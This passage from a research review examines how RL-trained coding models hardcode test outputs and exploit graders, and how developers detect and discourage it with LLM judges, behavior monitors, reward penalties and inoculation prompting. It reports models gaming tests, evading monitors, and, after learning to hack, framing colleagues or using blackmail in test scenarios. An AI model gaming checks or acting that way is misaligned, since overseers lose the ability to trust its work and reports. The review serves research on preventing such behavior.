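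If a branch matches one exact value, such as n == 10, testing with any other value runs the rest of the program. If the rest and the stored answer are both correct, the program is right on every input and the special case does no harm.

A constant can also be too ordinary to attract attention. One of Yao and colleagues' cases comes from Open Library, an online book catalog. The task was to move readers' notes from one record to another, keep both notes when two conflict, and report the number of failures. The official test had one conflict, and GPT-5.6 wrote a program that reported 1 failure however many conflicts there were. A search for suspicious constants would probably ignore a 1, but a test with several conflicts exposed the hardcoding. Yao and colleagues don't call this deliberate gaming, because the task description mentioned "one failure".

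Across five benchmarks, 1,545 of 4,487 passing programs (34.4%) failed at least one of the new tests. That figure includes every kind of unmet requirement, even features the official tests did not check, so it does not measure how often programs hardcode answers.

### What LLM judges catch and miss

An LLM judge can consider context that a script can't, such as whether a task calls for a table. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a set of 517 coding sessions, 268 with a hack and 249 without, to measure how well judges detect reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, which imitate conversations between a user and a coding agent and average about 26 messages. Three software engineers reviewed them and accepted about 81%. The hacks cover 54 types, including hardcoded outputs and chains of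 if statements that match test inputs.

The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it compared sessions in a group. The detection rate is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked sessions and one for honest ones, not the share of hacks found. Flipping a coin for each session in the full set would score about 50%, so 45% is poor. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged no honest sessions but missed most of the hacks, and comparing sessions raised its score by 34 points.

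Comparing rollouts would be easy to add to GRPO, which already samples a group of them for every task. However, the judges did better when more of the group was legitimate. They would therefore be least reliable when developers most need them, after hardcoding has spread to most of the rollouts.

Hardcoding seems to be among the easier hacks to recognize. The judges scored roughly 0.6 to 0.95 at naming the type of hack when an agent had changed the tests or targeted specific test cases, but only 0 to 0.4 for subtler types, such as using leaked information or misusing tools. They often excused a hack because the user had accepted the result, or dismissed a degenerate program as poor engineering. GPT-5 did much better as a judge in the study by Gabor and colleagues, where judges read one finished program for a well-defined problem instead of a long conversation.

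A judge also needs information about how the grader works. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model judged runs from the task, the agent's working record and the outcome, without information about how the agent's work had affected the score. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Random guessing would have done better, so the sampled runs may have been unusually misleading.

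Two judges can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two judges from different developers agreed on 93.6% of runs. When people labeled a small sample, each judge matched them on only 19 of 25 clear cases (76%). *BAITBENCH* describes that sample as a targeted check of disagreements, so 76% is not a fair estimate of overall accuracy. But even where the judges agreed with each other, people disagreed with them in 5 of 23 cases.

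Finding the exact step at which an agent cheated is even harder. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gave models 169 records of hacked runs and asked which commands were the hack. Four of the models had F1 scores between 51% and 53%. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 69% of the hacking commands, but only 55% of the commands it flagged were hacks.

### How early could the model have earned the reward?

A model's reasoning can look legitimate even when the answer came from a leak, so *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* measures how much of the reasoning the model needed and ignores its content. It cuts the reasoning short at several points and makes the model answer at each one. For programs, each answer's score is the share of tests passed. Plotting the score against the amount of reasoning gives a curve, and the area under it is a number between 0 and 1.

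Suppose the cuts come at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. A model that copies the expected outputs from the prompt might pass every test at every cut, which gives an area of 1. A model that doesn't find the solution until the 75% mark would pass no tests at the first three cuts and all of them at the last two, which gives an area of 0.375. The method flags a rollout if its area is larger than the model's average before reinforcement learning.

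In the programming experiment, the prompt included a complete solution and an instruction not to cheat. The researchers counted a program as a hack if the model failed when they replaced the leaked solution with a wrong one. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method reached an F1 score of about 0.6. A 32-billion-parameter judge that read this model's reasoning stayed below 0.1, because the reasoning gave a plausible justification for the copied code.

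The experiment tested copied solutions, not hardcoded outputs, although expected outputs in a prompt should also let a model pass early. The method works less well on easy tasks, because a capable model can write the loop for f with no reasoning, so its honest rollouts would score as high as hardcoded ones. It also assumes the model wasn't already cheating before training, since earlier cheating would raise the threshold.

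The scores can also help developers find the leak. In a mathematics experiment, researchers hid the answers in the prompts as question numbers. They sorted rollouts into two clusters by score and asked a language model to compare the clusters. The model identified the question numbers as the leak. Once developers find a leak, they can remove it from every task, which is better than catching rollouts one at a time.

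### Behavior monitoring in *The Verification Horizon*

The Qwen team's study goes furthest in using such inspection during training. The automated review of software repairs described earlier looked for six other behaviors besides overfitting to visible tests:

| Behavior | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
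| Basing the patch on how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the test set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing the tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All rollouts | | 60.0% |

The correlation between overfitting and passing was −0.112, on a scale from −1 to 1. The figures imply that about 64% of rollouts without overfitting passed, compared with about 52% of those with it. Overfitting is still a problem, because about a quarter of the rollouts that passed, and so earned the reward, were flagged for it.

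The category is also broader than hardcoding, since it covers any behavior specialized to the visible tests, including branches that depend on file paths or test names. In one example from a PHP date library, the agent noticed that the tests used the default conversion factors between units of time and wrote a branch that checked for them. That may be overfitting, but the program still calculates the dates.

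The Qwen team then added a behavior monitor to reinforcement learning. For each rollout, the system records the commands, network requests, Git operations, opened and edited files, and final patch. The monitor compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns. Each entry gives the evidence to look for, the risk and the response. If a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, the system penalizes individual tokens, which lowers the reward for that behavior.

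At intervals during training, an LLM agent reviews recent rollouts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If it finds a new recurring shortcut, the team adds it to the list for the next round.

The team compared training with and without the monitor on three software-repair benchmarks. These are the averages:

| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
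| Passed without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Triggered the monitor, passed or not | 37.76% | 1.31% |

*The Verification Horizon* calls the top row's results "hacked" solutions. With the monitor, the share of solutions without a detected shortcut rose by 20 points, but a developer who looked only at the total pass rate would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. Without the monitor, that share fell sharply late in training, even though the tests' pass rate could stay high.

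However, the drop from 28.57% to 0.56% is weak evidence about hardcoding. The study names these patterns: searching for the original fix, opening its code, querying identifiers of code changes, and reading web pages or project data that reveal the fix. The totals count all monitored shortcuts together, without separating out hardcoding. The same monitor was used to penalize shortcuts and to count them, so the totals omit any it doesn't recognize. A model can also game a judge used as a reward, and Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training.

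### What a wrong flag does to training

When hardcoding is rare, most of the programs that even a good judge flags will be honest. If 20 of 1,000 passing programs are hardcoded, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 18 hardcoded programs and 49 honest ones. Nearly three in four of its flags will be wrong. Requiring several judges to agree reduces false flags but misses more hardcoded programs. The judges unanimously flagged only 3.5% of the honest sessions in Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark.

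Under GRPO, wrongly flagging a correct program as hardcoded can make the model less likely to write it. If three of eight rollouts are correct, each of those three has an advantage of about 1.3. If the judge wrongly gives one of them zero reward, its advantage drops to about −0.6. On a harder task with only one correct rollout, the same mistake gives all eight rollouts zero reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

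These mistakes do limited harm if they are random, but a static rule makes the same mistake every time. For example, a rule that flags every table whose values match the tests rejects the natural solution to the days-in-a-month task in every rollout, so the model learns to write something more awkward. Egashira and colleagues' results on rejected answer formats suggest that this would usually delay learning rather than prevent it.

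Whether an imperfect judge makes hardcoding earn less than honest work depends on how often the model can solve the task. Suppose a program that passes earns a reward of 1 and a flagged program earns 0. If the judge misses a share m of hardcoded programs, hardcoding earns m on average. If the model honestly solves a share s of its tasks and the judge wrongly flags a share a of those solutions, honest work earns s(1 − a) on average. Hardcoding therefore earns less when m < s(1 − a).

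Suppose the model solves a task honestly 35% of the time (s = 35%). If the judge is wrong about 10% of hardcoded programs and 10% of honest ones, hardcoding earns an average reward of 0.10 and honest work earns 0.315. If both error rates are 30%, hardcoding earns 0.30 and honest work only 0.245. On tasks that the model solves 2% of the time, the judge would have to miss fewer than 2% of hardcoded programs for honest work to earn more.

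Wong and colleagues made a similar calculation for a small Qwen model that could overwrite its tests. Passing the tests was worth 3 points and compiling was worth 0.5. They simulated a 90% accurate monitor by randomly reversing one in ten correct labels. With that monitor, hacking earned 0.8 points on average and honest attempts earned about 1.25.

### What the checks cost

Static checks take almost no compute. Cutting the reasoning short requires several extra answers per rollout, and an LLM judge has to read each program or session it rates. Developers can use the judge less by running it only on programs that pass, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. The judge in that report reads the code and the grader, and submissions it classifies as successful hacks get zero reward. Programs that fail earn no reward in training anyway, but a study that counts every attempt at hardcoding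 has to judge them too.

A full audit with new tests is much more expensive. Yao and colleagues give costs for three benchmarks, which work out to about $9 per passing program. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent with 256 rollouts per update and 200 updates per round, or 51,200 rollouts per round. If half of them passed, auditing the passing ones would cost about $230,000 per round.

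Yao and colleagues also tried auditing only up to three programs per task and running every new test on the task's other programs. This found 72% of the failures found by the full audits, at 15% of the cost. But about half of the programs it rejected had passed the full audits. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to vague task descriptions, where a test can enforce one reasonable interpretation and reject programs that follow another. In training, developers would need to resolve those ambiguities before adding such tests to the grader.

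## What can be changed in training when some tasks can still be gamed?

Stronger tests and inspection reduce the number of tasks where hardcoding earns reward, but a training set with thousands of tasks will probably still contain some. Developers can then change what the model learns from those tasks by selecting the data differently, changing the reward for a detected shortcut, or changing the prompt.

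### Effects outside programming

Learning to hardcode answers makes a model a worse programmer and wastes some compute. Several experiments suggest that models that learn to exploit a grader also sometimes start to behave badly in situations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave worse in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in 2025 in models that had learned to hack the company's own coding environments.

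Those models and environments are private, so other researchers have rebuilt the experiment with open models. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 contest problems with incorrect tests, based on *ImpossibleBench*. The prompt described two ways to pass anyway, either by ending the program before the tests run or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Training lasted only 24 steps, and by the end, the runs that learned to hack did so in nearly every rollout.

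The researchers then put the models in scenarios without programming. In one, the model assists a trading firm and learns that the firm will expand its AI program if one more human manager is caught breaking securities rules, and the model can invent a violation. In another, it can use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that would detect misaligned AI. Jose and Stastny combined the results with an automated auditor's ratings of eight kinds of misbehavior. The combined score rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to.

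Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) got weaker results at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They copied Anthropic's three loopholes, none of which involves hardcoding. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, quit with exit code 0, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to use them under most training settings, but they did not consistently become misaligned. One 32-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 27% of the trading scenarios but averaged 6.4% across six misalignment tests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B barely changed.

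Milder shortcuts can have a similar effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset by Taylor and colleagues whose responses exploit the way they are graded. One task is to write a thank-you note, which is scored by counting phrases such as "grateful". The fine-tuned model gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

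None of these experiments trained a model on hardcoding alone, so they don't show how much harm a habit of writing `if` chains would do by itself. The effect also varies a lot between models, and a developer can't know in advance how a new one will respond, which is a good reason to stop the habit early.

### Removing bad examples and faulty tasks

Cleaning the fine-tuning data is the simplest change, and it was the most effective remedy in *Countdown-Code*. It also tolerates an imperfect checker. If the checker had missed 10% of the hacks and wrongly removed 5% of the honest examples, about 19 hacks would have remained among some 14,660 examples, reducing their share from 1.2% to 0.13%. Wrongly removing an honest example loses only that example, whereas wrongly flagging a correct program during GRPO can train the model away from it. Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack, though, so their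 result doesn't show that 0.13% would be low enough.

Faulty tasks are harmful during reinforcement learning because, when a visible test has a wrong expected answer, only a program that hardcodes that answer earns reward. Dropping such a task loses no useful training signal, since programs that actually compute the answer never earned reward on it.

The usual way of choosing tasks can make this problem worse. Developers prefer tasks that a model passes sometimes but not always, since GRPO learns only from groups of rollouts with different rewards. A faulty task that the model passes by hardcoding in one rollout out of eight looks the same as a hard but useful one. Pass rates are reliable only if the developer first removes hardcoded programs from the count or confirms that a reference solution passes. For this reason, the Qwen team's task filter, described earlier, checks the tests against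 the project's own fix.

### Closing only the easy loopholes

Developers are likely to find the obvious loopholes first, so it would help to know whether closing only those is enough. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a project to test this. The group collected about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, some trivial and others hard even for strong open models. Each exploit has its own vulnerable grader, and a secure grader scores the same programs. The difference between the two scores measures hacking.

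The project has not answered this question, because reinforcement learning produced too little hacking to study. The models, mainly Qwen 3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, were very slow to learn to hack unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two graders' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Much of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker grader missed.

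The group then fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25% of the cases and Qwen 3 32B fewer than 5%. So some models that learn to exploit one set of loopholes also exploit new ones, and closing the easy loopholes after a model has learned to exploit them may not stop it from exploiting others.

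A follow-up experiment gives some reason to close loopholes before training. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on some kinds of exploits and tracked how often it used others. The model produced two exploits in about 10,000 attempts at the first checkpoint, and the more complicated kinds generally appeared later. The early exploits also looked accidental. At an early checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5% of 56 exploits, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits later in training.

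If reinforcement learning begins the same way, a model first finds easy loopholes by accident, and training then reinforces them. Closing those loopholes would remove the accidents that start the process. It probably wouldn't prevent all hacking, because even at a rate of two exploits per 10,000 attempts, a run of 51,200 rollouts would contain about ten. *The Verification Horizon* reaches a similar view of software repair. Cleaning up the environment reduces the reward from known leaks, but some shortcuts depend on where the agent chooses to look for information, and cleaning beforehand can't remove all of those.

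Hardcoding from visible tests is among the easiest loopholes to exploit because the prompt contains everything the model needs, so closing it should be a top priority.

### Penalizing or discarding flagged programs

When a checker flags a program as hardcoded, developers can lower its reward or exclude the rollout from the update. Under GRPO, these choices have quite different effects. The table gives the advantage of one hardcoded program in a group of eight, where ordinary failures earn 0 and programs that pass without hardcoding earn 1.

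| What the flagged program receives | Two honest programs also pass | Nothing else passes |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward of 1 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Reduced reward of 0.25 | −0.1 | +2.6 |
| Reward of 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Reward of −1 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| Left out of the group | no update | no update |

All the penalties make hardcoding less likely on tasks that the model can sometimes solve. On tasks it can't solve, a penalty does this only if it sets the reward below that of an ordinary failure. If a detected hardcoded answer gets a reward of 0, the same as an ordinary failure, training doesn't discourage the model from hardcoding again, and any hardcoded answer that the checker misses earns the full reward.

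A negative reward also makes an imperfect checker more useful. Suppose a flagged program earns −P and the checker misses a share m of hardcoded programs. Hardcoding then earns m − (1 − m)P on average, which is worse than failing honestly when

m < P / (1 + P)

The checker can miss up to half of the hardcoded programs with P = 1, but none with P = 0. On tasks that the model solves 2% of the time, a reward of −1 therefore raises the share that the checker can miss from under 2%, as calculated earlier, to about half.

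A larger penalty P also makes wrong flags more harmful. If the checker wrongly flags 10% of correct programs, a correct program earns 0.8 on average when P = 1. When P = 9 it earns 0 on average, the same as a program that fails the task. Wrong flags do the most harm on hard tasks, where the flagged program may be the only one in its group that works. With P = 1, GRPO would give that program an advantage of −2.6 and train the model to produce it less often.

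If the checker wrongly flags a good program, discarding it wastes the program but doesn't train the model to avoid writing it. However, discarding also doesn't train the model to avoid hardcoding. It removes flagged programs from the average, so the remaining rollouts, including any hardcoded programs the checker missed, carry more weight in the update.

A strong penalty suits a check that rarely flags honest work, such as one that flags a program only if it fails a hidden test and contains the visible tests' answers as constants. If the only evidence is a language model's opinion, it is better to discard the rollout than to penalize it. In either case, developers need to keep reading a sample of rollouts, because Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work during training.

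### Paying for an honest report of failure

With an ordinary grader, a model that can't solve a task can't earn any reward honestly. Developers could change that by giving a small reward, say 0.25, when the model states that its program doesn't work or that a test contradicts the task.

Under GRPO, rewarding reports of failure could help when no hardcoded program in the group is rewarded. If one rollout reports its failure and the other seven simply fail, the report has an advantage of +2.6, as large as a lone hardcoded program gets. But if one of the other seven is a hardcoded program that earns 1, that program has an advantage of about 2.6 and the report only about 0.3. Hardcoded programs therefore still have to be caught. If flagged programs earn 0, the reward for a report has to be larger than the share of hardcoded programs that the checker misses.

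Rewarding reports of failure could also teach the model to give up. If it must choose between reporting failure immediately and attempting the task, a reward of 0.25 for reporting makes that the better choice on every task it solves less than a quarter of the time. An agent that can try first and report afterwards doesn't face this choice. If it solves a share s of its tasks and reports the rest, its average reward is s + 0.25(1 − s), which is more than 0.25 as long as it solves some of them. This only works if the agent can tell whether it has succeeded. The grader can check part of the report by running hidden tests, but checking a claim that a test is faulty requires a reference solution or a person.

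*ImpossibleBench* gave agents a way out of this kind by letting them ask for human help, but the agents had already finished training and earned no reward for asking. Their behavior suggests that some models will take an honest exit when offered one, but it doesn't show what would happen if training rewarded the exit thousands of times.

Rewarding honesty on other tasks seems to do little to prevent hacking. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS-20b to follow a short list of rules, including being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it on coding environments that rewarded hacking. This second stage raised the hacking rate on impossible LiveCodeBench problems from 3% to 38% for the original model, without the rule training, and the models trained on the rules also learned to hack. Continuing to reward following the rules on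 other prompts during the second stage did not reduce the hacking.

The rules did have some effect outside coding, since these models still hacked less than the original model on the mostly text-based tasks in School of Reward Hacks. But the rules also reduced the share of coding hacks that monitors caught. If developers want a reward for honesty to compete with the reward for hardcoding, they should probably give it on the same coding tasks.

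### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts rather than the reward. Developers add a sentence that allows or requests the shortcut, then remove it when they use the model.

A simplified calculation shows why this might help. Suppose a model writes a hardcoded program with probability p and an honest one otherwise. Training on a hardcoded example raises the model's score for hardcoding in proportion to 1 − p. With an ordinary prompt and p = 2%, this factor is 0.98. If the prompt asks for hardcoding and p rises to 90%, the factor is 0.10. The same example then changes the model about a tenth as much, and it does so in a context where hardcoding was the right response.

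Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation, which they illustrate by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, but still often in capitals. It had mainly learned to use capitals, the trait that the instruction didn't account for.

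### Inoculation against hardcoding

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method directly on hardcoded programs. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model on MBPP exercises. Each prompt showed one test, and each training response passed that test by returning a stored value. They then gave the model new exercises and counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed one of two hidden tests.

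The model trained with ordinary prompts learned to hardcode. When the training prompts asked for code that would work only on the given test, the model hardcoded less and solved more exercises. With two of the four wordings, it solved more than it had before fine-tuning, although every program in its training data was hardcoded. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned from those programs how to follow instructions and write valid Python.

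Asking for a general solution only after training, without inoculation, worked less well than any of the four wordings. Adding unrelated instructions to the training prompts, such as not to write C#, was also much less effective. Applying inoculation to correct programs caused no significant loss of performance, which is reassuring for developers who don't know which of their examples are hardcoded.

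The simplified explanation doesn't account for the Qwen result, where inoculation worked even though none of the prompts made the original model hardcode, so p never rose before training. Perhaps the model learned during fine-tuning to associate hardcoding with being asked for it. For Mixtral, which had already learned to follow instructions, prompts that drew out more hardcoding tended to work better (a correlation of 0.57), but inoculation helped only slightly.

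*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that any change of prompt between training and testing can make a model show less of what it learned, whether good or bad. Part of the apparent protection may therefore come from the mismatch rather than the meaning of the instruction. Rephrasing the inoculation prompts during training brought back more of both the wanted and the unwanted behavior at test time. Unrelated instructions worked poorly in the study by Wichers and colleagues, which shows that meaning also matters, at least in that study.

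The instruction also has to name the behavior developers want to prevent. Tan and colleagues trained a model on School of Reward Hacks with a much vaguer instruction, which told it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. They then tested the model without that instruction on coding problems with a few visible tests, such as flagging fraudulent payments in a list of transactions. A language model judged whether each program was hardcoded. The inoculated model was much less likely to hardcode, but it still gamed the kinds of tasks it had trained on.

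The vague instruction limited the spread of the habit but did not remove it. If the training data had consisted of if chains, the same instruction might well have failed to remove those too. Wichers and colleagues used an instruction that described hardcoding, and hardcoding declined.

### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

Both of those studies used fine-tuning on a fixed set of responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so an instruction to take the shortcut also makes the model take it more often. When Khalifa and colleagues told two Qwen models that they could override the checking function, both exploited it in almost every training rollout. After the researchers removed that statement, the hacking almost disappeared.

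A low rate of hardcoding at test time doesn't mean that the models learned what the tasks were supposed to teach. Once every rollout in a group passes by hacking, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing more from the task. An inoculated model could therefore finish training with little practice at programming, even if it rarely hardcodes answers at test time. This fits the lower true reward that Khalifa and colleagues saw with inoculation.

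Wichers and colleagues suggest a variant that might avoid this. The model writes its programs in response to the ordinary prompt, and the training system adds the instruction only when it calculates the update. Hardcoding would then be no more common in the rollouts than usual. Tan and colleagues cite work by Azarbal and colleagues in which changing the context this way reduced similar gaming during reinforcement learning.

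The evidence on wider misalignment is mixed but mostly favorable. Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case. It learned to hack, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to hack. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models. Some of the protection remained when the prompt was also present at test time, so it can't all come from a difference between the training and test prompts.

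Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model six times, each with a different instruction about hacking, and the highest misalignment in two scenarios came from runs with inoculation prompts. This could be due to chance, because misalignment rates were low overall and they did only one run per instruction, compared with Jose and Stastny's five per condition.

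#### Documents instead of prompts

Adding an instruction to every training prompt is awkward, and developers can't do it for training that someone else does later. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to give the model the same message in advance. They fine-tuned it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and then ran the same reinforcement learning without the inoculation prompt.

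The documents led the model to describe hacking favorably, defend that view in debates and approve of its own hacked programs, but they didn't protect it from misalignment. Models given the documents became more misaligned than those without them, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 per run compared with 0.25 to 0.36. They also learned to hack sooner.

A second set of documents linked reward hacking to a style of ethical reasoning that the model had not associated with hacking. This time, the models that learned to hack did adopt the style. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but, at this scale, can't override an old one between cheating and bad character. They tested one model in one environment, so larger sets of documents or other models could give different results. For now, a model's stated attitude to hacking is poor evidence of how it will respond to being rewarded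 for it.

### What inoculation leaves in place

A model trained with inoculation still learns to hardcode, but it learns to do so under a particular instruction, and a similar instruction may turn up in ordinary use. Tan and colleagues found that other prompts, including some that had not appeared in training, could still bring out behavior that inoculation had suppressed. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* cites a 2026 finding by Dubiński and colleagues that misalignment can seem to be gone but still appear in response to such triggers.

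This matters for hardcoding because a prompt saying that the only goal is to pass the tests is close to what programmers really ask coding agents to do. Users are much less likely to ask by accident for code that fails on every input outside the tests, so that instruction should be safer to train with. Before release, developers can test the model by asking it in several natural ways to make failing tests pass, then running its programs on fresh inputs.

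Inoculation is most useful for loopholes that developers suspect but can't find or close. If developers know that a model can copy the expected outputs, hiding those outputs removes the reward for hardcoding, and the task can still teach programming.
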